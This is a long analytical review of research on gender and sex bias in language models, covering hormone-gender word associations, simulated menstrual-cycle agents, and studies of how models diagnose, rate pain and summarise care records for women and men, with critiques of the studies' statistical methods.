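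Researchers could test whether a pattern is accurate or exaggerated by having the models answer the daily questions that Pletzer and colleagues gave to women. Simulating 68 characters over 75 days would produce ratings on the same scale as the women's. In the women's records, sociability usually peaked around ovulation, but it hardly changed in some women and fell in a few. Giving all 68 characters the same pattern would therefore be stereotyping, even if the average were correct. The test should use current models because the ones that generated the original prompts are now old.

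### Revealing bias and amplifying it

Levinson and Agostino argue that their method can serve as an auditing tool for biases about gender, health and emotion. It has an advantage over asking a chat model directly what menstruating women are like, because the model would probably give a careful answer. A model that writes a character's thoughts has to supply details, and these may reveal associations that a direct answer would leave out. The method also produces hundreds of texts with little effort, so researchers can find patterns that no single text would show. With proper controls, it could be a useful audit.

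The researchers also acknowledge that agents with an artificial menstrual cycle could amplify the biases they reveal. This could happen because the method has one model write a character description that another model follows as an instruction, including any stereotypes in it.

They also suggest that agents with cycles could become more empathetic companions by mirroring the energy and mood a user reports. But an agent doesn't need a simulated cycle to respond to a mood the user has already reported. If a developer let the agent infer her mood from the day of her cycle, it might treat her as sad when she was fine, or attribute a reasonable complaint to hormones.

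*My AI Agent Feels Gray on Her Period* (Levinson, Agostino and Hu) describes an art installation for NeurIPS 2025 based on the same idea. It had three stations, each with an agent that visitors could talk to. One agent had a menstrual cycle, another had one but hid how it was feeling, and the third had a 24-hour rhythm. Diary entries, lights, humidity and touch conveyed each agent's supposed state to visitors.

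The artists' "masked" agent, which hid its feelings, draws attention to something many women do. Levinson and Agostino point out that acknowledging hormones in public is often taboo. In the Spanish survey described earlier, some participants went to work in severe pain because they feared seeming less committed. But the masked agent also depends on the assumption that women have a mood to hide during their periods. A woman who feels fine during her period may look the same as one who is concealing distress, and the installation encourages visitors to suspect distress. The installation's title also presents gray as the mood of a period.

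The title also calls the agent "her". Levinson and Agostino argue that giving a model a biological rhythm inherently gives it a gender, and they see this as a way to explore how ideas about gender and technology shape each other. The claim is plausible for the menstruating agents but less so for the one with a 24-hour rhythm, since everyone has one.

Masking may also make visitors think the agent has real feelings behind its words. Levinson and colleagues invite visitors to learn how an AI agent "may feel" on a given day, but they describe the agents as a new kind of prompt structure. The feeling the masked agent hides is therefore part of a role people designed for it. A fourth agent, with a menstrual cycle but no instructions about mood, would have let visitors see which feelings the model added by itself.

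## How models tie hormones and organs to the words "woman" and "man"

A model that attributes a woman's mood to her hormones has to associate some hormones with women. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, measured this association by giving models the beginnings of sentences, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and comparing the probabilities of endings such as "a man" and "a woman". The sentences assign no role and mention no feelings, so they avoid the main weakness of the simulated menstrual cycle.

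The models linked testosterone with men and oestrogen with women, and these links seemed stronger in larger models. Hafner and colleagues consider this harmful, but a critic could reply that the models have simply learned some biology.

### Ten sex characteristics and seven gender terms

The researchers tested whether models learn the folk understanding of gender, the view that it is binary, fixed and determined by physical sex. They chose five pairs of sex characteristics: male and female, penis and vagina, prostate and uterus, testosterone and oestrogen, and XY and XX chromosomes. They used one sentence for each of the ten characteristics, and each sentence could end in seven ways: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" or "two-spirit", a term used by some Indigenous North Americans.

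The study covered 16 models: four versions each of GPT-2, T5 and Llama 3, two of RoBERTa and two from Mistral. They ranged from 60.5 million to 70.6 billion parameters. All were base models, so the results don't show how chat models answer users.

The researchers measured the probability each model gave to each ending, rather than asking the models to write anything. When a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities. For example, if "nonbinary" consisted of three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, its probability would be 0.0005.

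### How a log probability ratio works

Many of these probabilities are tiny, so the researchers compared them with log probability ratios:

log probability ratio = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

This equals the natural logarithm of the ratio P(A)/P(B). It is zero when A and B are equally probable, 0.69 when A is twice as probable as B, and 2.30 when A is ten times as probable. It is negative when B is more probable.

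To see how a hormone affects an ending, Hafner and colleagues let A be the ending's probability after the female characteristic and B its probability after the male one. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Ending | After "The person who has estrogen is" | After "The person who has testosterone is" | Log probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a woman | 0.012 | 0.004 | 1.10 |
| a man | 0.002 | 0.010 | −1.61 |
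| nonbinary | 0.000003 | 0.000001 | 1.10 |

"A woman" is three times as likely after a mention of oestrogen, and "a man" is five times as likely after a mention of testosterone. "Nonbinary" is also three times as likely after oestrogen, even though it is still 4,000 times less likely than "a woman" there. These ratios remove the effect of how common a word is, so they are a good measure of how a hormone changes a model's prediction, but they don't show whether the model would ever write the word.

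### Which endings the models preferred

In all ten sentences, the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral, gave the highest probability to the ending that fits the folk understanding. The largest versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 did so in most of them. No model ever gave the highest probability to one of the other five terms.

The log probability ratios mostly agreed. "A man" was usually more likely after a male characteristic and "a woman" after a female one, and the pattern for "a man" was more consistent in larger models. The five other terms had no consistent pattern, although smaller models often linked them slightly more with female characteristics.

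Hafner and colleagues argue that even small differences are meaningful because a model gives the same probability every time. That rules out chance variation between runs, but it doesn't show that the result would hold if the wording changed. All ten sentences follow one template, and the researchers did not test others. A wording such as "Someone with high testosterone is usually" might produce different probabilities.

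### Whether larger models make the link stronger

To compare models, the researchers combined all the endings and sentences into one index, which ranged from 0.42 for the smallest T5 model to 3.22 for Mixtral. Larger models tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between size and index (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). In all five families, the largest model scored higher than the smallest.

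The formula printed in the paper can't have produced these values. Seven endings and ten sentences make 70 pairs, of which ten fit the folk understanding and 60 don't. The formula is:

index = (sum of ln P for the 10 fitting pairs − sum of ln P for the 60 other pairs) / 7

A model with no preference can score above zero on the index, although Hafner and colleagues write that a value above zero indicates the folk understanding. This is because the formula subtracts six times as many logarithms as it adds, and the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. If a model gave every ending in every sentence a probability of one in ten billion, which is within the range on the paper's charts, each logarithm would be −23.03. The index would then be (−230.3 + 1,381.8) / 7, or about 164, which is about 50 times Mixtral's score.

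The caption to the results chart describes a different calculation, with ten sentences and six gender terms. Hafner and colleagues may have compared the fitting ending with each of the six others in every sentence and averaged the 60 log probability ratios. A model that gave every ending the same probability would then score zero, as they intended. But the published values look too small for this calculation as well. A score of 3.22 would mean that the fitting ending was typically only 25 times as likely as the others, and the charts suggest much larger gaps. The paper doesn't link to any code, so readers can't check which formula the researchers used.

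Averaging the 60 ratios would also be flawed, because five of the six comparisons in each sentence involve a rare word. A model that gave "a man" and "a woman" a probability of 0.01 in every sentence, and each of the other five terms 0.0001, would not connect sex characteristics with gender. Yet its index would be 5 × ln(100) / 6, or 3.84, which is higher than Mixtral's.

The rise with model size could therefore partly reflect how well larger models learn which words are common. The finding that "a man" followed male characteristics more consistently in larger models is better evidence, because that comparison doesn't depend on how common the phrase is. But the larger models also tend to be newer and trained on different text, so size may not be the cause.

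### Gender terms less likely than "windscreen"

The researchers also measured how likely the models were to end the same sentences with each of 47 random nouns, such as "windscreen" and "courthouse". In the largest T5 model, all five terms other than "a man" and "a woman" were less likely than the typical noun. In Mixtral, this was true of "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". Hafner and colleagues suggest that such models may not have learned that these words refer to people.

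A simpler explanation is that words such as "genderqueer" are rare. Tang et al. (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, give this reason for models' poor performance with newer pronouns such as "xe". A rare word is also more likely to be split into several tokens, and each extra token lowers its probability. But "The person who has testosterone is windscreen" is ungrammatical, so we might expect a model that knew what "genderqueer" meant to prefer it to "windscreen".

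Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the probability of "genderqueer" after "The person is" and after "The windscreen is". If the word were much more likely after "The person is", the model would have learned that it describes people, even if the word was rare. If the probabilities were similar, Hafner and colleagues would probably be right. Rarity could still cause harm, since a model that has seen few sentences about nonbinary people may answer their questions badly.

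### Mental illness and gender terms

A second set of sentences began "The person who is a woman has" or "The person who is nonbinary has" and ended with one of 110 conditions, 40 mental and 70 physical. For each condition, the researchers calculated a log probability ratio comparing the gender term with "a man". They then tested whether the ratios were generally higher for mental illnesses than for physical ones.

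They report that models consistently associated the transgender and nonbinary terms with mental illness. For "a woman", they found this only in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. But their significance tests were less consistent. The gap between mental and physical illness was significant for all six terms in the largest GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, but for only three in the largest T5 model and two in the largest Llama model. The smaller RoBERTa model had no significant gap for any term.

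Clinical writing may explain part of the association. In 2013, the main American manual of mental disorders replaced "gender identity disorder" with "gender dysphoria". Neither was among the 110 conditions, but "body dysmorphia", a different condition with a similar name, was often near the top for these terms. The models may have confused it with gender dysphoria. The researchers did not compare the associations with medical evidence, so the test can't distinguish stereotypes from real differences in how common an illness is.

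The results for women suggest that these models were not repeating medical facts. Iron deficiency is more common in women than in men, largely because of menstruation. Yet in two of the GPT-2 models and the largest T5 model, it was among the three conditions least associated with "a woman". The largest GPT-2 model linked women most strongly with somatic symptom disorder, a diagnosis for people whose distress about physical symptoms is considered excessive. That matches the habit of treating women's pain as emotional, but it is one result from an old model. The test included no menstrual or gynaecological conditions, so it can't show whether models overestimate how many women have PMDD.

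### Later tests of chat models

No published study appears to have repeated the hormone-sentence test with chat models. Doing so would be difficult with many leading models because outsiders can't see the probability of every possible ending. They would have to ask the same question many times and count the answers, which doesn't work for an ending with a probability of one in ten billion. Researchers have instead tested related behaviour.

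The closest work, *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues, 2026), asked seven chat models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, to give a medical appointment to either a transgender patient or a cisgender one (someone whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth). The models saw each of 100 pairs of patients once in each order. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for mental health appointments, much as the base models had associated transgender people with mental illness.

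When Hirsch and colleagues asked the models directly, all of them answered that both patients deserved equal treatment. Requiring an explanation often narrowed the gap in gynaecology but widened it in mental health. Adding symptoms of equal urgency reduced the gaps but didn't remove them. One weakness is that the main text doesn't specify whether both patients in a gynaecology pair had the relevant organs. If some pairs set a cisgender woman against a transgender woman, choosing the cisgender woman for a uterine ultrasound would be correct. However, one of Llama 3 70B's explanations relied on the false assumption that gender-affirming care removes the need for such a scan.

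Chat models can also distinguish anatomy from gender. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) quotes a chat model's answer about health screening for a transgender man, which recommends cervical screening "if cervix present" and states that screening is "anatomy-based, not identity-based". This is a single answer, but it shows that a model can associate a cervix with women in general and still give correct advice to a man who has one.

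Stereotyped assumptions were also uncommon in a small test of mental health questions. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) found them in two of 50 replies to people who mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity and in none of 50 replies to people who said they were straight. A difference of two replies could easily be due to chance.

Newer models may also rely less on biology to explain gender. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (2026) used a program to estimate how strongly models' texts implied biological essentialism, the idea that biology determines what women and men are like. For texts about women, the score rose from 0.253 in GPT-2 to 0.511 in GPT-4, then fell to 0.197 in one of the GPT-5 tests. Scores for texts about men rose and fell similarly. The rise fits the trend Hafner and colleagues found in base models, and the fall suggests that the trend need not continue. But the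 study treats these scores only as supporting evidence.

However, stereotypes about gender don't depend on biology. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked chat models how society views different groups. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 rated nonbinary people lowest for competence, as did the people surveyed. The question was about society's views, so an accurate answer would repeat the stereotype. But when the models wrote freely, they also produced more negative descriptions of nonbinary people, with a focus on hardship.

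In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) tested how GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5 act out gender in conversation. They told the models to be anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine", without mentioning bodies, and 1,060 people chatted with them. The feminine versions wrote longer messages with interjections such as "aww" and endearments such as "sweetie", while the masculine versions wrote shorter, more direct messages. These recent models still associate femininity with showing emotion, at least when told to act feminine.

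### Whether an accurate association is a bias

One argument for leaving the association alone is that most people with a uterus call themselves women, and most people with a prostate call themselves men. Hafner and colleagues give no figures that contradict this. A language model's task is to predict text, so it should give the more common ending a higher probability. The association is also useful, because a model that didn't connect ovaries with women might miss an ovarian cause of a woman's pain.

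The factual premise is stronger for organs than for hormones. Women and men both have testosterone and oestrogen, in different amounts, so "The person who has testosterone" describes nearly everyone. A reader will probably take the phrase to mean a high level, which makes "a man" a reasonable guess, but high levels also occur in women. Hafner's examples are transgender women, intersex people and cisgender women with polycystic ovary syndrome. A case report reproduced in *R2MED* (2025) describes a 22-year-old married woman with XY chromosomes, internal testes, no uterus and more testosterone than is normal for women. The sentences about testosterone and XY chromosomes could therefore lead a model to the wrong answer about a real woman.

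Hafner and colleagues accept that language often links gender with sex, but they object to treating the link as a definition. Defining women by having a uterus or being able to conceive excludes transgender women and cisgender women who can't become pregnant. It also treats women who don't want children as marginal members of the category. In a summary of the study, Hafner and colleagues add that a model that applies this definition could misjudge the needs of women who have been through menopause or had a hysterectomy. For the same reason, they criticise researchers who removed gender stereotypes from word vectors but deliberately kept the link between "she" and ovarian cancer.

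They also argue, following the philosopher Judith Butler, that language shapes what people consider normal. If millions of people use models that nearly always complete "The person who has a uterus is" with "a woman", other possibilities may become harder to imagine. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how the models affect readers.

Philosophers face a similar difficulty when they try to define "woman". *Science Fiction Double Feature* argues that the concept seems to be connected to sex biology, since it is otherwise hard to explain what makes it a gender. But to recognise the full range of transgender identities, a definition also has to allow for people whose gender does not match their sex biology. To reflect both points, a model would have to associate the word with biology but allow exceptions.

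The log probability ratios can't settle the dispute because a common association and a strict definition can produce the same numbers. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people with a uterus call themselves women, and one of every 100 people with a prostate does. An accurate model would then have a log probability ratio of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, for "a woman". A large ratio is therefore not evidence that a model exaggerates the association, and a rising ratio may mean that models are becoming more accurate. Hafner and colleagues show that base models learned the association, but not that they treat it as a definition.

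The difference matters when a model knows something about the individual. The appointments study suggests that some chat models rely on the typical case when a patient's details contradict it, which would be a mistake even if their averages were correct. Researchers could test this directly by giving models exceptions. For example, they could measure how likely a model is to continue "Maria had her uterus removed last year. Maria is" with "a woman", then repeat the test with "appendix" in place of "uterus". If "a woman" were much less likely in the uterus version, the model would be treating the uterus as part of what makes Maria a woman. Researchers could also describe a transgender man's appointment about his uterus and count how often the model calls him "she".

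## Diagnoses, pain ratings and care notes for patients who differ only in sex

Researchers have tested whether language models treat a patient differently when only the patient's sex changes, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, models listed different possible diagnoses for women and men in more than half of the cases. In another, 17 models rated women's and men's pain almost identically. In a study of care records, one model described women's disabilities less directly than men's, while another model from the same year showed no difference. The studies used different tasks and models, but part of the conflict comes from how the researchers counted differences.

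### What models could learn from clinicians

In 2008 Chen and colleagues studied patients who came to an emergency department with acute abdominal pain. Women and men had similar pain scores, but 45% of the women received an opioid, compared with 56% of the men. Women were also less likely to receive any painkiller (60% compared with 67%), and they waited longer. The gap is what we would expect if staff took women's pain less seriously, though women and men with similar pain scores may have different illnesses that need different treatment. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite this gap as a pattern that models might learn from medical text.

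Clinicians may also treat women's pain as psychological. In an experiment by Hirsh and colleagues (2014), clinicians assessed simulated patients with low back pain and gave higher ratings to antidepressants and mental health referrals when the patient was a woman. Only the female clinicians did this, so bias among male doctors doesn't explain the result. Young and Matthews consider the evidence on sex less consistent than the evidence on race and made no prediction about how models would treat women.

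Similar problems occur with heart disease. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, cite research showing that doctors are less likely to refer women with chest pain to a cardiologist than men with similar symptoms. Men can also go undiagnosed. Women receive more mental health diagnoses than men, but Lin, Njoo and colleagues (2022), in *Gendered Mental Health Stigma in Masked Language Models*, point out that this is partly because men are less likely to seek help. A model that learned from records of these referrals and diagnoses could miss a woman's heart attack or a man's depression.

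### Guessing a patient's sex

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 50 short case descriptions that clinicians wrote for the study. The cases covered 44 specialties, and the clinicians designed them so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial route to a diagnosis. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model, and newer versions have since replaced most of them. The researchers ran every prompt ten times at each of three temperature settings.

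In the first experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues removed all signs of the patient's sex and required each model to answer "male" or "female". All four models labelled the patients in psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology female every time, and those in cardiology and urology male every time. (In their discussion, they write that models often labelled cardiology cases female, which contradicts their results.) In the second experiment, the models could also abstain. The table shows the results at a temperature of 0.5.

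| Model | "Female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | "Female" when allowed to abstain | "Male" when allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 12% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 80% | 10% | 10% |

When forced to guess a patient's sex, GPT-4o mini favored one sex most strongly, but it always abstained when allowed to. With the option to abstain, Gemini no longer favored "male", while Claude's preference for "female" grew to three to one. Forced guesses therefore reveal associations, but they poorly predict how a model would behave in a clinic, where staff rarely need it to guess a patient's sex.

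The results for individual specialties also rest on very few patients. Fifty vignettes spread over 44 specialties leave most specialties with only one. Each model saw each vignette ten times, so its 20 answers for endocrinology and 20 for pulmonology came from two vignettes each. "Every psychiatry case" may therefore refer to ten answers from each model about one fictional patient.

Depression and generalised anxiety disorder are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. Tsintsiper and colleagues argue that a model reflecting these figures would sometimes output "male", so a result of 100% "female" must be a stereotype.

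The temperature setting weakens this argument a little. To apply a temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives "female" odds of 2 to 1, a temperature of 0.5 squares them to 4 to 1, so the model answers "female" 80% of the time instead of 67%. At a temperature of 0.2, the odds become 32 to 1, or 97%. But this is not enough to explain the psychiatry result. Even with an 80% chance each time, four models would all answer "female" ten times out of ten only about once in 7,500 attempts.

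A better objection is that always naming the more likely sex gives the most correct guesses. A doctor who had to guess the sex of 100 patients with depression would do best by saying "female" every time. Developers train chat models to give correct answers, which may teach the models to guess the same way. Always giving the same answer is therefore compatible with an accurate belief about averages, although acting on that answer would be a serious mistake.

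Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the probabilities directly. They gave sentences such as "___ takes medication for depression" to RoBERTa, an older kind of model that fills in blanks. Across 11 mental illnesses, it gave words for women a total probability of 32% on average, and words for men 19%. The ratio of 1.7 to 1 is within the range for depression and anxiety, although the 11 illnesses also included schizophrenia and others with different ratios. For physical illnesses such as diabetes, the gap between women and men was only 4 percentage points, so most of the 13-point gap for mental illnesses was specific to mental health.

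The gap was widest in sentences about someone getting treatment, which fits the fact that men seek help less often. It shrank to 5 points in MentalRoBERTa, a version with further training on mental health discussions from Reddit. But MentalRoBERTa also gave women a higher probability than men in sentences that expressed anger at a person with a mental illness (25% against 14%) or blamed them for it (6% against 3%). ClinicalLongformer, which was trained on medical notes, gave men a slightly higher probability and mostly filled the blank with neutral words such as "patient". These models are now mainly of historical interest, but their differences suggest that the training text matters a good deal, as it may for the illness associations of the base models described earlier.

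### Different diagnoses for the same symptoms

In their third experiment, Tsintsiper and colleagues stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses in order. They ran the female and male versions of each vignette ten times each, then combined each set of ten lists into one by taking the five diagnoses with the best median rank. The table shows how often the final lists for the woman and the man differed by at least one diagnosis.

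| Model | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 78% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 62% | 58% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 58% | 72% |

Most of the differences behind these percentages were small. The researchers measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of diagnoses two lists share divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both. Two lists of five that share four diagnoses contain six distinct ones, so they score 4/6, or 0.67. At a temperature of 0.5, the average scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, and lists that differed typically did so by only one or two diagnoses.

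The paper doesn't report which diagnoses changed. Tsintsiper and colleagues illustrate their method with a man's list that includes a blood clot in the lung and a woman's that has a panic attack instead, but this example isn't one of their results. Without the real diagnoses, we can't tell whether the models were more likely to attribute women's symptoms to psychological causes. Some changes may have been correct. A doctor might reasonably put an ovarian problem fifth on a woman's list, even if the first steps of diagnosis were the same for both sexes.

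The more serious problem is that the lists might have differed even if the patient's sex had stayed the same.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is how often a model changes its answer when someone runs the same prompt again. If changing a patient's sex changes the answer no more often than running the prompt again, the test has found no effect of sex.

The floor can be surprisingly high. Suppose a model recommends a strong opioid for a certain patient with probability p, whatever the patient's sex. Two separate runs disagree when one recommends the opioid and the other doesn't, which happens with probability:

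noise floor = 2p(1 − p)

The floor is 18% if p is 0.9 and 50% if p is 0.5. In the second case, half of the recommendations would appear to change with the patient's sex even though the model ignored it.

Young and Matthews tested four models that anyone can download. They described patients in emergency or post-operative pain and asked whether the patients should receive a strong opioid. They measured how much the answers differed between two runs for the same patient, then compared that with the difference after changing the patient from a white man to a woman, a person of another race or both.

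| Model | Recommendation changed for the same patient | Recommendation changed for a different patient |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% |

The last column shows that Gemma's treatment changed for almost one patient in five, but nearly all of those changes would have happened even if the patient's race and sex had stayed the same.

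Tsintsiper and colleagues did not compare lists for the same patient, so we don't know how often their lists would differ by chance. Merging ten lists removes only some of the random variation. If two diagnoses are almost equally likely to take fifth place, either could end up on the final list. In all four models, the lists differed more often at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.2, as we would expect if randomness caused many of the differences. It may not have caused all of them, since more than half of the lists differed even at 0.2, where answers vary less.

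The researchers could settle the question with data they already have. For each vignette, they could split the ten lists for the man into two sets of five, merge each set, and check whether the two merged lists differ. They could then compare a merged list from five runs for the man with one from five runs for the woman. If the merged lists differed in 55% of vignettes when both were for the man and 60% when one was for the woman, sex would have little effect. If they differed in only 10% when both were for the man, most of the published differences would be due to the patient's sex.

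### When the model plays a female or male doctor

Liu and colleagues changed the doctor's gender instead of the patient's. They gave six models the role of a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender, then showed them 117 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz, with the images described in words. The models chose a diagnosis from a list and judged whether the patient's gender was relevant to it.

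The diagnosis hardly depended on the doctor's gender. In 91% to 97% of cases, a model was either right under all three personas or wrong under all three. This measure can overstate consistency, because it counts three different wrong answers as consistent. Judgements about the patient's gender were less stable. GPT-4.1 gave the same judgement under all three personas in more than 90% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81% and Llama 3.1 8B in only 59%.

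Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times, but their main results don't show how often a judgement changed when the persona stayed the same, so some of the inconsistency could be noise. But noise is unlikely to explain why Llama 3.1 more often answered that the patient's gender was relevant when given a male persona than when given a female one (p < 0.001), because random changes would have gone in both directions about equally.

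The results for individual specialties are much weaker. In cardiology, the male persona judged the patient's gender relevant in 30.8% of cases and the female persona in 23.1%. These percentages fit 13 cases, which would make the difference a single patient. Liu and colleagues also suggest, as a hypothetical example, that a male persona might blame a woman's chest pain on stress while a female persona orders heart tests. They did not check whether the patient's gender was relevant in each case, so we can't say which persona judged better.

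### Pain ratings from 17 models

Young and Matthews ran their largest test in November 2026. It covered 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some were tested with more than one setting, for a total of 24 configurations. Most configurations answered questions about six cases the researchers had prepared with a language model's help and 50 from Q-Pain, a set of cases written by a clinical expert. The patients were Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and women or men. The prompt either stated these traits or implied them through the patient's name.

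The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews compared every other group with white men on the same cases. To reduce noise, they also used the same seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, where possible.

None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Young and Matthews also tested whether the ratings were equivalent. Of the 238 differences in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, 237 were reliably smaller than a quarter of a point. Ratings for women did not differ consistently from ratings for men.

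When Young and Matthews corrected for multiple testing only within each model's results for one outcome, six differences were significant. In all six, a Black patient was given a higher pain rating or offered an opioid more often than a white man. Three of these Black patients were women, but a Black woman and a white man differ in both race and sex. Only the comparisons between white women and white men isolate sex, and they make up 198 of the total, or one in seven.

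The evidence on opioids is less precise. For 229 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons, the difference in how often a model offered an opioid was reliably within 10 percentage points. The gap in the emergency department was 11 points, so most of these comparisons rule out a bias that large. But 68 of them don't rule out a gap of more than 5 points, which would affect many patients if hospitals used the model widely. In the first study, which had only six cases, Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 points.

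The researchers avoided a false finding by using several names. When only the name revealed who the patient was, Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than white men's. Most of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker, whose pain ratings averaged 7.67. The other white man, Todd Walsh, averaged 7.77, about the same as patients in the other groups. If Greg Baker had been the only white man, the researchers might have concluded that the model was more sympathetic to women and minorities.

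#### The choice of model mattered more

Recommendations varied far more between models than between patients within any one model. On the same Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 in 93%. When Young and Matthews ran a higher-precision copy of Gemma 3 through an online service, it recommended the high dose for him in 31% of its answers. The software and prompt format also differed, so the higher precision may not explain the change.

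In these cases at least, a hospital's choice of model would therefore affect its patients' treatment more than their sex would. The expert's answer was always a low dose, but a higher dose is not always worse care.

#### What short answers could miss

The models had to answer in a fixed format, with room for one sentence of explanation. Young and Matthews saved these explanations but did not analyse them. If a model rated a man's and a woman's pain at 8 and offered both an opioid, their treatment would count as equal even if the model explained that the woman seemed anxious.

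The six cases that the researchers prepared already describe how each patient behaves. A patient with a kidney stone, for example, is pacing and grimacing. In a real emergency department, a clinician has to observe the patient and interpret the behaviour. The viewers of the filmed baby let its supposed sex influence them at this step. A model that is given the behaviour as a fact has less opportunity to make the same mistake.

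The right treatment may also have been too obvious, since stereotypes may have more influence when the evidence is unclear. In 9 of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain questions, the model offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time. In an early version of the experiment, the models copied the patient's own pain rating in 61% to 100% of their answers when the case included it, so Young and Matthews removed it. Copying might be desirable in practice, because it would mean accepting the patient's account, but it doesn't show how the model would rate the pain without it.

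### Summaries of care records

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether a person's gender affects what models leave out when they summarise care records. The study used records of 617 older people who received care from a London local authority, each with a 200 to 500 word description of the person's needs written by social workers. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a gender-swapped version of each description, and discarded pairs that didn't match sentence by sentence. Rickman also excluded texts about mastectomies or domestic violence, because a swap would have changed the situation they described.

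Four models then summarised both versions at six different maximum lengths. Two of them, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, dated from 2024, and two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, from 2019. This produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), the university's announcement of the study, mistakenly gives the larger number as the number of pairs.)

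Llama 3 showed no significant difference between women and men on any measure, while Gemma showed many. The table lists some of the words Gemma used at significantly different rates in equal numbers of summaries for women and men.

| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| able | 689 | 848 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
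| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

In one pair, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility. Its summary of the same record for a woman described her as independent "despite her limitations". In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses for the men and found almost no cases. Instead, Gemma had mostly left out details about the women.

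Gemma seems to have written more directly about men in general, using both "able" and "unable" more often for them. The word "text" appeared more in women's summaries, which often began with a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", while a man's often began with a statement about the man himself. These word counts suggest a more complicated pattern than playing down women's needs, but a vague summary can still harm a woman if a care manager uses it to decide how urgently she needs help.

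The average difference was also smaller than the examples suggest. Gemma used about 5% more words for physical health problems in its summaries of men, and 8% more for mental health problems. "Disabled" is the most striking word in the table but the weakest evidence, because Gemma summarised each version of a record six times, so the 18 uses could come from as few as three people's records. BART had the opposite pattern, using the word 18 times for women and never for men.

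Gemma's summaries mentioned women's mental health less often than men's, which doesn't fit the stereotype of the emotional woman. BART's summaries fit it in some respects. They used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men, and one woman's summary ended by stating that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which the matching summary for a man left out. But BART also used "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women. Emotion words in these summaries seem to vary by model rather than follow one stereotype.

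Rickman did not measure a noise floor, but Llama 3 showed no differences under the same procedure, so the procedure doesn't create them by itself. Rickman also repeated the experiment with about 400 invented care notes, and Gemma again wrote more about men's health and used "text" and "describe" more for women.

No one knows how far this affects real care. More than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE, but it is unclear which models. Rickman did not test whether social workers who read the summaries would give women less help, and an in-person visit might correct a false impression. According to The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, study finds* (2025), Google responded that the study had used the first generation of Gemma, that the third was already available and should perform better,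 and that it had never recommended the model for medical use. Gemma 3 treated women and men alike in the pain test, but that doesn't show whether it would still leave out women's illnesses when summarising a record.

### Why the studies disagree

Random variation affects the studies' two measures differently. Tsintsiper and colleagues counted how often two lists failed to match. Random variation can only raise this number, so it will be above zero even if a patient's sex has no effect on the model's output. Rickman compared how often particular words appeared for women and for men. Random variation makes this comparison less precise, but it doesn't favour either sex, so it mostly cancels out over thousands of summaries. Gemma's consistently more direct language about men is therefore better evidence of bias than the much larger percentages for diagnoses.

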